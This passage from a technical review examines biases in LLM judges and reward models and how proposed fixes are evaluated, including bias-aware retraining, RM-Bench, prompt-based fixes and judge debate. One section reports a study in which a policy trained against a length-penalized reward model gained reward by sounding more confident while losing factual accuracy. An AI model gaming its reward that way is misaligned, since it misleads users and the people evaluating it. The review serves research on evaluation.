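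### Retraining judges on attractive wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these biases by retraining. They took an existing set of preference pairs, kept the better answers unchanged, and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with subtle errors and a prominent misleading feature. For an instruction asking for 2 plus 2 "but spooky", one added answer gave the result as "undoubtedly" 666.

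GPT-4o also checked the new answers and discarded 11.9% of them because they were no longer clearly worse. In one case, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the supposedly worse answer had become a well-organized and useful guide to debating. Decisions by Qwen3-235B, a model from another family, matched GPT-4o's 83.7% of the time.

For reward models, the usual training method takes one pair at a time and pushes the score of the better answer above that of the worse. The new method compares the better answer with all the wrong ones at once. Let s⁺ be the judge's score for the better answer, s⁻ its score for the original worse answer and s₁ to sₙ its scores for the added wrong answers. Training minimizes the loss

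L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between scores. The loss approaches zero when the better answer scores far above all the others.

The next table compares ordinary training with the new method, which Zhou and colleagues call bias-aware training, for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. RMB, like RewardBench, is a general benchmark with an answer key.

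| Measure | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, bias-aware | Llama, ordinary | Llama, bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias sensitivity rate | 33.3% | 12.2% | 31.2% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy before the change | 77.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy after the change | 56.9% | 80.5% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| JudgeBench | 60.9% | 58.3% | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| RMB | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
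| RM-Bench | 69.8% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The bias sensitivity rate fell by about two thirds. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method largely preserves general judging ability. The results for these reward models support that conclusion on three of the four general benchmarks, where scores rose by 0.5 to 2.8 points. On JudgeBench, however, Qwen lost 2.6 points and Llama lost 4.0.

These losses are 9 and 14 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so they could be due to chance. The Llama loss would be statistically significant only if the two versions of the judge disagreed on 44 pairs or fewer, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many they disagreed on. But a generative judge built on Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop, scoring 49.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 53.4% after the same training without the added answers. It also scored 0.7 to 2.5 points lower on each of the other three benchmarks.

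The added answers may not be the only cause. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen reward model on them with the ordinary method, its bias sensitivity fell to 14.4% and its JudgeBench score rose to 63.1%. So most of the reduction in measured bias came from the data, and a developer could get that reduction without the loss on JudgeBench. The comparison used only one training run per setting.

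For the generative judge, adding one biased pair for every four ordinary ones lowered the rate from 20.7% to 10.8%. Using equal numbers gave no further improvement (11.9%) and lowered the RMB score from 61.6% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues warn that too many biased pairs distort what the judge learns about quality.

They also trained judges on the OffsetBias data, 8,504 pairs that Park and colleagues had made for the same purpose. The rates fell much less, to 29.6% for the Qwen reward model and 27.7% for the Llama one. But the comparison favours the new method, because its training data and the benchmark cover the same list of biases. It also doesn't test how either method would affect biases outside the list, such as those that BiasScope found.

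### Overcorrection or easier pairs?

In the table, the retrained Llama judge was right more often when the misleading feature was present (83.7%) than when it was absent (77.2%). This is odd because a judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well in both cases.

The published percentages show roughly how many verdicts changed in each direction:

1. Before the change, the judge was right on 77.2% of 3,004 pairs, or 2,319.
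2. Of these verdicts, 9.3% turned wrong, or 216, which left 2,103.
3. After the change, it was right on 83.7% of the pairs, or 2,514.
4. The difference between 2,514 and 2,103 is 411, the number of verdicts that turned from wrong to right.

The same calculation for the Llama judge with ordinary training gives about 748 new mistakes and 153 corrections. Retraining therefore reversed the direction of the effect. McNemar's test on the retrained judge's 216 new mistakes and 411 corrections gives χ² = 60, far beyond what chance would produce. The bias sensitivity rate doesn't include the corrections.

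Overcorrection would explain this pattern. The judge may have learned to treat citations, formatting or a confident tone as signs of a wrong answer. If so, it would reject the worse answer more readily once the feature was added.

The training data could have taught the judge this. GPT-4o put the features only on the added wrong answers, so a judge could lower its loss by penalizing them without checking the content. Park and colleagues had acknowledged the same danger in their own data, which "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". They advised using it only alongside ordinary preference data, and Zhou and colleagues did mix the two kinds.

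In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how one-sided training can backfire. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, two-option questions with a claim that most people had chosen one of the options. They trained one version only on questions where the claimed majority was wrong and another on an even mix. This table shows the share of answers that stayed the same when the claim was added.

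| Training | Majority was wrong | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Only wrong majorities | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Half wrong, half right | 80.0% | 89.7% |

A test with only wrong majorities would have ranked the one-sided training first. The even mix gave almost the same protection without making the model less likely to accept correct claims. It raised accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% when the majority was wrong and from 83.8% to 91.9% when it was right. Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their result shows that a model can learn to oppose a cue, but not that Zhou and colleagues' judges did so.

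The pairs may also have become easier. Every pair with altered text had to pass Gemini 2.5 Pro's check after the change, but the original version did not have to pass it. Some of the added features are real faults. Padding wastes the reader's time, and an invented citation is a false statement, so a judge can be right to mark them down. The two students checked whether the worse answer was still worse, but did not check whether the gap in quality had grown.

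Some judges without the new training also corrected many of their wrong verdicts. The Skywork model in the earlier table corrected 243 of 510 (48%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 40%, compared with 60% for the retrained Llama judge. Easier pairs could therefore explain a good part of the 411 corrections, unless the Skywork model and Claude also penalize some of the features.

Only a mirrored test, which the paper does not report, could settle the question. Zhou and colleagues would have to add each feature to the better answer, remove it from the worse one and pass the new pairs through the same filter. The retrained judge should again score close to 84% if the rewritten pairs are just easier, but much lower if it has learned to penalize the features themselves. For features such as citations, the test would need genuine examples, because a judge should penalize fabricated ones wherever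 they appear.

During training, statements of gender or race appeared on wrong answers, but the benchmark puts them on the better answer. A judge that had learned to distrust such statements would therefore do worse on these 624 identity pairs. A separate rate for these pairs could have hinted at whether this happened, but Zhou and colleagues give only the overall rate for the retrained judges. An overall rate of 9.3% is compatible with a rate as high as 45% on the identity pairs.

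### What tests in both directions have found

In one part of CALM, Ye and colleagues tested bias in both directions by having a model rewrite either the better or the worse answer in an emotional tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 97.0% of its verdicts when the worse answer was made sad, but only 25.9% when the better answer was. Anger and fear produced almost the same figures. If only the worse answer had been rewritten, as in JudgeBiasBench, Claude would have seemed almost unaffected by tone, even though it was strongly biased against emotional answers.

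Reward models can have the same problem with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the two with 83% accuracy on JudgeBiasBench. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. They then checked whether the models preferred each correct answer to the wrong one.

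The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was long, but several newer ones did worse and sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their makers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. JudgeBiasBench could not have detected this, because its long answers are always wrong.

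Fein and colleagues also tried a fix that does not depend on the direction of the bias. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. They averaged these lists for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction p in which the model encodes length. Then they removed that component from every answer, with p scaled to length one:

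h′ = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gap both in the model that favoured long answers and in those that penalized them, without a significant loss of accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2. The method did not work well for sycophancy, which the researchers think the models encode in a more complicated way.

### RM-Bench: crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes the mirrored comparison. It has 1,327 instructions in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The judge compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one, for nine comparisons per instruction.

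| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Comparisons are labeled easy or hard on the assumption that judges prefer elaborate answers. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy comparisons and the less elaborate one in hard comparisons. A judge unaffected by style would score about the same on both. The difference between the two scores shows the strength and direction of any style bias.

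| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | +42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | +24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | −11.9 |

The Skywork model here, an older relative of the one in JudgeBiasBench, chose the correct answer less than half the time when the incorrect one was more elaborate. SOLAR was instead biased against elaborate answers. Its hard score was the highest among the 20 models with the best averages, so a benchmark of only hard comparisons would have ranked it first among them. The easy comparisons show that part of that score came from this bias.

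Zhou and colleagues tested their retrained judges on RM-Bench but published only the average, which rose from 67.3% to 70.1% for Llama. If a liking for elaborate answers turned into an equally strong dislike, the easy and hard scores would roughly swap and the average would barely change. The rise therefore suggests that any new dislike of length or formatting is weaker than the old liking, but it could also come from better judgment of content. Publishing the easy and hard scores separately would have shown, without further testing, whether the judges had come to dislike length or formatting.

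RM-Bench doesn't test the effect of citations, flattery or a confident tone. Its concise answers are summaries of the detailed ones, so a judge may have good reason to prefer the longer version of a correct answer. In chat, the concise answers have about 40 tokens (word pieces) and the detailed ones 350 or more. The link between RM-Bench scores and training results is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the policies' results on other tasks. That is higher than the 0.21 for RewardBench, but with so few reward models it is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

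### A bias can move to another feature

A mirrored test can reveal overcorrection for the feature it varies, but a fix may also give another feature more influence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the 11.4% rate on JudgeBiasBench. To counter a possible bias toward longer answers, they subtracted a penalty that grew with the answer's token count.

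The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. The policy answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy. The penalty reduced the reward for long answers, and the policy gained reward by sounding confident instead.

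Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably separate three outcomes: a fix that works, a fix that moves the bias to another feature, and a fix that makes the trained policy worse. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because training leads the policy to produce answers outside the set, and two judges that agree on the whole set can score those new answers differently.

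They recommend having at least two models optimize against the repaired judge, through training or best-of-N sampling, and measuring how length, confidence and sycophancy change along with correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

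## Nine bias fixes compared on three test sets

Researchers usually test each bias fix on different items and with different judges, which makes the results hard to compare. Soumik tested several fixes on the same items with the same five judges. A later revision of the paper corrected two faults in one of the test sets and changed several conclusions. The two versions therefore also show how much conclusions about a fix depend on the test.

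### Judges, fixes and test sets

The judges are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.3-70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each judge is given a question and two answers and replies "A", "B" or "tie". The paper's nine strategies include the baseline, a plain prompt, so there are eight fixes. The paper gives results for four of them: position swap, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, and a combined fix that uses the rubric and the step-by-step instruction in one prompt, along with a position swap. If the two verdicts in a position swap differ, Soumik records a tie.

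Results for the other four (two kinds of voting, a reference answer and a larger combination) are available only in the released data.

People labeled the 400 pairs of chatbot answers that Soumik sampled from MT-Bench, and they called 97 of them (24%) ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, collected preferences from 58 experts and found that strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

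The 200 pairs from LLMBar have no ties. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), one answer in each LLMBar pair is objectively better. In 319 of the benchmark's 419 pairs, the worse answer doesn't follow the instruction but often looks good. The other 100 come from ordinary preference data, although Soumik describes the whole set as adversarial.

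The third set has 375 pairs, which Soumik built to isolate single biases. In most of them the answers should be about equally good, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. A signed score measures the bias:

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature − share where it picks the other answer

If a judge picks the formatted answer in 40 of 50 pairs, picks the plain one in 4 and calls a tie in 6, its score is 0.80 − 0.08 = +0.72. A negative score means that the judge avoids the feature. A score near zero can mean either that the judge always calls a tie or that it picks at random.

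### Why position swap helps on one set and hurts on another

Position swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 points, but it lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points. The difference comes from ties, since a tie can be the correct verdict on MT-Bench but never on LLMBar.

With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called only 3% or 4% of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties, so these judges missed most of the 97 pairs that people called ties. A judge that calls 12 ties (3%) can agree with people on at most 315 pairs, or 79%. Position swap raised these judges' share of ties to between 13% and 21%, and some of the new ties matched the human label.

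A little algebra shows when the trade pays off. Suppose a judge picks a different winner in each order on a share d of the pairs, and people call a share t of those pairs ties. Before the swap, the judge is wrong on the human ties and right on about half of the rest. After the swap, it is right on the human ties and wrong on the rest. Its accuracy changes by

d × [t − (1 − t)/2] = d × (3t − 1)/2

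So the swap helps if people call more than a third of these pairs ties. People call only 24% of all MT-Bench pairs ties, but the share is probably higher where a judge contradicts itself, because those answers tend to be close in quality. On LLMBar, t is zero and the judge loses d/2, so a loss of 6.5 to 11.1 points means the judge changed its pick on about 13% to 22% of the pairs.

These losses also depend on the scoring rule. If a tie earned half a point, the swap would leave the average LLMBar score unchanged. Soumik rejects half credit because the systems that use a judge's output need a definite verdict.

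The controlled pairs did not show how much order mattered. To measure position bias, Soumik showed each judge two identical answers, and no judge scored above 0.04. But a judge can recognize that two texts are identical and call a tie, even if order affects its choice between answers that differ. The score would also miss a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

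### The combined fix on both sets

The combined fix helped Claude and Llama on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it made Llama much worse. These are the figures from the revised version:

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |

Claude's gain on LLMBar is only eight pairs and could be due to chance. Llama's net loss of 26 pairs is statistically significant by McNemar's test, no matter how many individual verdicts changed.

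Results for the separate fixes help to explain the difference. The first version reported these accuracies on LLMBar:

| Judge | Plain | Position swap | Rubric | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.5% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 78.9% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 75.9% |
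| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.5% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70.0% | 53.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave every judge its best score, and position swap lowered every judge's score. For Llama, the rubric also lowered the score by 6 points, and the combined fix did worse than any of its parts. The combined fix raised Claude's score, but only half as much as step-by-step reasoning alone did. A developer who tested only the combined fix on Claude would see an improvement and might never learn that one part of it lowered the score.

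On MT-Bench, step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped Claude by making it choose a winner more often. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but it agreed with people on only 58% of the pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, it called 14 ties, and its agreement rose 7.3 points.

### How much 400 pairs can show

The next table compares the effects on MT-Bench in the two versions, in percentage points. The last three columns refer to the revised version.

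| Judge and fix | First version | Revised version | Corrected | Broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, combined | +11.2 | +11.5 | 69 | 23 | <0.0001 |
| Flash, combined | +1.2 | +7.5 | 47 | 17 | 0.0003 |
| Claude, step-by-step | +7.2 | +7.3 | 62 | 33 | 0.004 |
| Flash, position swap | +2.5 | +4.7 | 31 | 12 | 0.006 |
| Llama, combined | +3.8 | +4.5 | 45 | 27 | 0.045 |
| Llama, position swap | +2.3 | +3.0 | 26 | 14 | 0.082 |
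| GPT-4o, position swap | −2.4 | +2.3 | 39 | 30 | 0.336 |
| Gemini Pro, position swap | +4.6 | +0.8 | 19 | 16 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, combined | +2.8 | +0.8 | 42 | 39 | 0.824 |

The judges' verdict counts also differ between the versions, which suggests that Soumik reran at least some of the judges. The effects for Claude and Llama barely changed, while those for the other three judges changed by 2 to 6 points. The providers may have updated GPT-4o and the Gemini models between runs, because the model names he used for them don't specify an exact version. The Claude name included a fixed date.

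These shifts changed the paper's advice. The first version recommended position swap for Gemini Pro on ordinary data, citing a 4.6-point gain, but that gain shrank to less than one point in the revision. The combined fix barely helped Flash in the first version, but the revision's main practical finding is that Flash with this fix agrees with people most often (71.0%) and costs about $0.001 per verdict, a fifteenth as much as Claude with the same fix.

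Soumik estimates that a test of 400 pairs can reliably detect effects of 4 to 5 points. That assumes a fix that changes 40 to 50 verdicts from right to wrong or back. If m verdicts change in this way among n pairs, the smallest net effect that a test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × √m / n

For m = 45 and n = 400, this gives a limit of 4.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning changed 95 of Claude's verdicts in this way, which raises the limit to 6.8 points. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a fix does nothing. For example, the combined fix raised GPT-4o's agreement by less than a point, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +5.

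Testing many fixes can also produce false positives. Testing four fixes on five judges takes 20 comparisons, and if no fix had any effect, about one comparison would still reach p < 0.05 on average. The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this by setting stricter thresholds. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

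The paper is inconsistent about how many effects survive. In its table of McNemar tests, only the effects of the combined fix on Claude and Flash do. Step-by-step reasoning for Claude has a p-value of 0.004, which misses the third threshold of 0.0028. But Soumik's abstract counts it as a third surviving effect, using a p-value of 0.0009 from a regression fitted to all the fixes at once. The regression pools chance variation across fixes, so it can overstate the certainty for a fix that changes unusually many verdicts. McNemar's test is safer for a single before-and-after comparison. Still, Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning is probably real, because it was almost the same in both versions and the first version reported a larger gain on LLMBar.

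The first version also cited improvements in 18 of the 20 comparisons as evidence, a result that would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because all four fixes for a judge share one baseline run. If that run happens to go badly, all four fixes look useful. The revised version replaced this argument with the regression.

### Correcting the controlled pairs

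In the first version, the formatted answer always came first in the formatting pairs, so the bias score mixed a preference for Markdown with a preference for the first answer. For the revision, Soumik added a copy of each pair in the opposite order and averaged the two scores. For example, a judge that scores +0.8 with Markdown first and +0.4 with Markdown second has a formatting bias of +0.6, and the remaining 0.2 of the first score comes from position.

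The length scores had a similar fault. A language model was supposed to lengthen each of 50 answers, and its rewrite always came first in the pair. In 16 pairs the rewrite was shorter than the original, but the first version of the paper still scored every choice of the first answer as a choice of the longer one. The revision checks which answer is longer.

| Judge | Formatting, revised | Length, first version | Length, revised | Length, step-by-step | Length, combined |
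|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.76 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.24 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

(The last two columns are also from the revised version.)

Formatting scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 in the first version and now range from 0.10 to 0.76. Four judges still clearly prefer Markdown, but GPT-4o hardly does. Its average could have fallen that far only if it strongly preferred the plain answer when the plain answer came first, or if its verdicts on the original pairs also changed. In the first case, GPT-4o was mostly picking whichever answer came first, a bias that the test with identical answers had missed. Soumik still calls formatting the dominant bias, but Llama's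 length score is now slightly larger than its formatting score.

The conclusion about length changed more. In the first version all five judges appeared to prefer shorter answers, and now three of them prefer longer ones. If the verdicts themselves stayed the same, the two scores show where the change came from. For Gemini Pro, let x be the net number of choices for the longer answer in the 34 pairs where it came first, and y the same number in the 16 pairs where it came second:

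x + y = 0.40 × 50 = 20
x − y = −0.24 × 50 = −12

This gives x = 4 and y = 16. Gemini Pro would have picked the longer answer in all 16 pairs where the expansion had failed, and only slightly more often than not in the others. The same calculation gives 16 for Claude and Llama. The shorter answer in these 16 pairs was a failed expansion, so the judges may have had good reason to reject it, and the revised scores may overstate the bias towards length.

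Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Together with the apparent preference for unpadded answers, this had suggested that judges respond to quality rather than length. That argument no longer works for the three judges that now appear to prefer longer answers, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also get all 25 pairs right.

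### Effects on biases a fix did not target

Step-by-step reasoning and the combined fix also moved most judges towards longer answers. Under the combined fix, GPT-4o went from almost neutral to +0.28, and Claude's slight preference for shorter answers reversed. A score based on 50 pairs has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so most of the individual shifts could be chance. However, four of the five shifts under the combined fix go in the same direction. In the first version, the combined fix seemed to remove almost all of Llama's length bias (−0.02), but after the correction, Llama's +0.56 is the highest length score in the table.

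The combined fix can raise both a judge's preference for long answers and its agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, because those labels may favour long answers too. Higher agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a judge has become less biased.

The first version reported that some fixes also reduced formatting bias. Averaged over four judges, step-by-step reasoning lowered the formatting bias score by 0.14, and the combined fix lowered it from 0.84 to 0.58. But the Markdown answer always came first in these pairs. Position swap alone lowered the score by 0.12, although a judge that really prefers Markdown would choose it in either order. So at least part of the reductions probably came from judges favoring the first answer less.

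### Do people prefer formatted answers too?

A judge's liking for Markdown might reflect a real advantage for readers. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the formatting pairs in random order and chose the answer they would rather use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time overall, and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. (A third person had picked the first answer every time, so the analysis leaves those responses out.)

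| Reader | Chose Markdown | Chose plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Llama called ties in the remaining cases, so when it did pick a winner, it nearly always picked Markdown.

The gap suggests that four of the judges are biased, but the rates alone do not prove it. If 57% of readers preferred the Markdown version of every pair, even an unbiased judge asked which version most readers prefer should choose Markdown every time. The better argument for bias is that the two versions have the same content and people could barely agree on a winner, so a careful judge should have called many more ties. The 57% is also a rough figure, because it comes from only two readers, one of them the paper's author.

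The preference for Markdown also varies by subject. Averaged over both orders, Gemini Pro scored +1.00 on mathematics and +0.25 on creative writing, while GPT-4o preferred plain text for creative writing (−0.45). Markdown may improve technical answers. If so, an instruction to ignore formatting in every subject could correct a bias in one and remove a sensible preference in another.

### A separate model that looks for bias

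Another kind of fix leaves the judge's prompt unchanged and has a second model check the judge's verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to detect bias related to length, position, majority opinion and emotional tone. The detector reads the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict looks biased. If so, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.

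For the length test, the team took school mathematics problems and cut each correct answer down to the final number, but left the wrong answer with its full working. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges on this test by 37 points. On the LLMBar items that Yang and colleagues used to test length bias, the same detector raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 69.1%. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 79.2% on the same items.

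The larger detector may partly be doing the judging. On LLMBar, the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 scored 53.9%, 71.9% and 75.3% on their own, but all three scored about 80% with the larger detector. If the detector only reminded them about bias, the stronger models should still score higher. If its output also indicated which answer was better, all three could reach the same level.

In the length test, the correct answer was always the shorter one, so a detector could do well by treating every choice of a long answer as biased. To check for this, Yang and colleagues built a set in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels fell to zero accuracy on it, while the one trained to write an analysis still performed well. This is good evidence that the second detector wasn't simply overcorrecting, at least for length.

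The detector was less useful to newer judges. When Yin and colleagues tried the 8-billion-parameter version with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, it made all three less consistent when the answers changed places, even though its training had covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Asking each judge to criticize its own verdict worked better, improving results for 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, although the accuracy tests had no mirrored versions.

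### Debate between judges

Having models argue about a verdict can also make it less stable. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which one model gave a verdict, another criticized it, and the first then kept or changed it. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after they swapped the answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim about majority opinion or asked the judge to reason first.

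Consistency fell after one round of debate for every pairing of judge and critic, and two more rounds did not restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, its consistency under a change of order fell from 82.1% to 71.5% after the first round and was 71.7% after the third.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Some of the drop may be noise, though, because a critic told to disagree can lead repeated debates on the same question to different outcomes. DeepSeek-V3's largest first-round drop on MT-Bench, from 88.3% to 75.8%, came when the only change was a request to reason first, which favours neither answer. Running each debate twice on unchanged pairs would show how much of the drop is due to bias.

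In a different setup, several judges gave verdicts independently, and another model read them and either chose one or wrote its own. Consistency then dropped much less, by no more than about 2% in most cases.

The choice of critic also matters. Ma and colleagues changed how one critic handles word order internally, so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After three rounds of debate with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were reordered was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% without debate and 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself.

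## Rewording the judge's prompt: how far the scores move

Before crediting a fix that edits a judge's prompt, a tester needs to know how many verdicts would have changed if the prompt had been reworded without changing its meaning. Besides staying stable under such rewording, a judge needs to change its verdicts when the rubric's meaning changes.

A test of stability alone would pass a judge that ignores its rubric and always picks the better-written answer, even though no change to the rubric could fix that judge. A judge that guesses at random would pass a test of responsiveness alone, because it will change half of its verdicts after any edit.

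### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Judges can also change their verdicts when the prompt stays exactly the same, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. The measure was the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

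flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the variation was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20% with each judge. Yagubyan also randomized the order of answers across runs, so some flips may come from position bias. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the averages to 2.8% and 7.9% but did not remove the variation.

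Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on ten of the pairs, with two judges and 20 runs per prompt. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and judge (25%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%). This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the interval is wide, the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and the majority verdict on closely matched pairs can change by chance with only 20 runs.

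*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of wording from this noise. It tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true, pick the more relevant of two passages, pick the better of two answers, or rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. For judging whether a statement was true, for example, one wording used "factually correct" and another used "accurate".

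Their main measure compares two rates of agreement:

ΔJSS = share of items with the same verdict under two wordings − share with the same verdict in two runs of one wording

On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for the better answer and 3.4 for relevance. The researchers then grouped the judges by maker, since models from one company may share weaknesses. They set 2 points as the threshold for practical importance, and with this grouping they could establish a larger loss only for coherence and truth.

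Four of the judges show why the comparison with repeated runs matters. These are their rates of agreement on coherence:

| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 |

Llama's and DeepSeek's ratings are about equally consistent across wordings, but for different reasons. Llama's ratings change only when the wording does, while DeepSeek changes a third of its ratings even when the wording stays the same. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote could help DeepSeek but not Llama.

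A small difference doesn't prove that a noisy judge is insensitive to wording. Let pₖ be the probability that the judge gives verdict k under one wording and qₖ the probability under the other. Two runs agree with probability Σpₖqₖ across wordings, and on average with probability ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) within one wording. The difference is

ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

A judge that always answers yes under one wording and no under the other has a ΔJSS of −1. If noise makes it give those answers only 80% of the time, agreement is 32% across wordings and 68% within one, so ΔJSS shrinks to −0.36, although the wording still reverses its usual answer. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues averaged only the results with at least 90% agreement between repeated runs, which excluded DeepSeek's above.

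The 25 judges include no OpenAI model, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, so every judge looked less stable than it was. In the pairwise tasks, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and stable.

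*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring rules, which reject correct answers in unexpected words. This is also a more general objection to findings of this kind, but the study reworded the prompts of the models under test, not those of a judge. A judge in JudgeSense returns one label from a short list, so a scoring rule is much less likely to misclassify its answer.

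### Rating scales and the layout of the rubric

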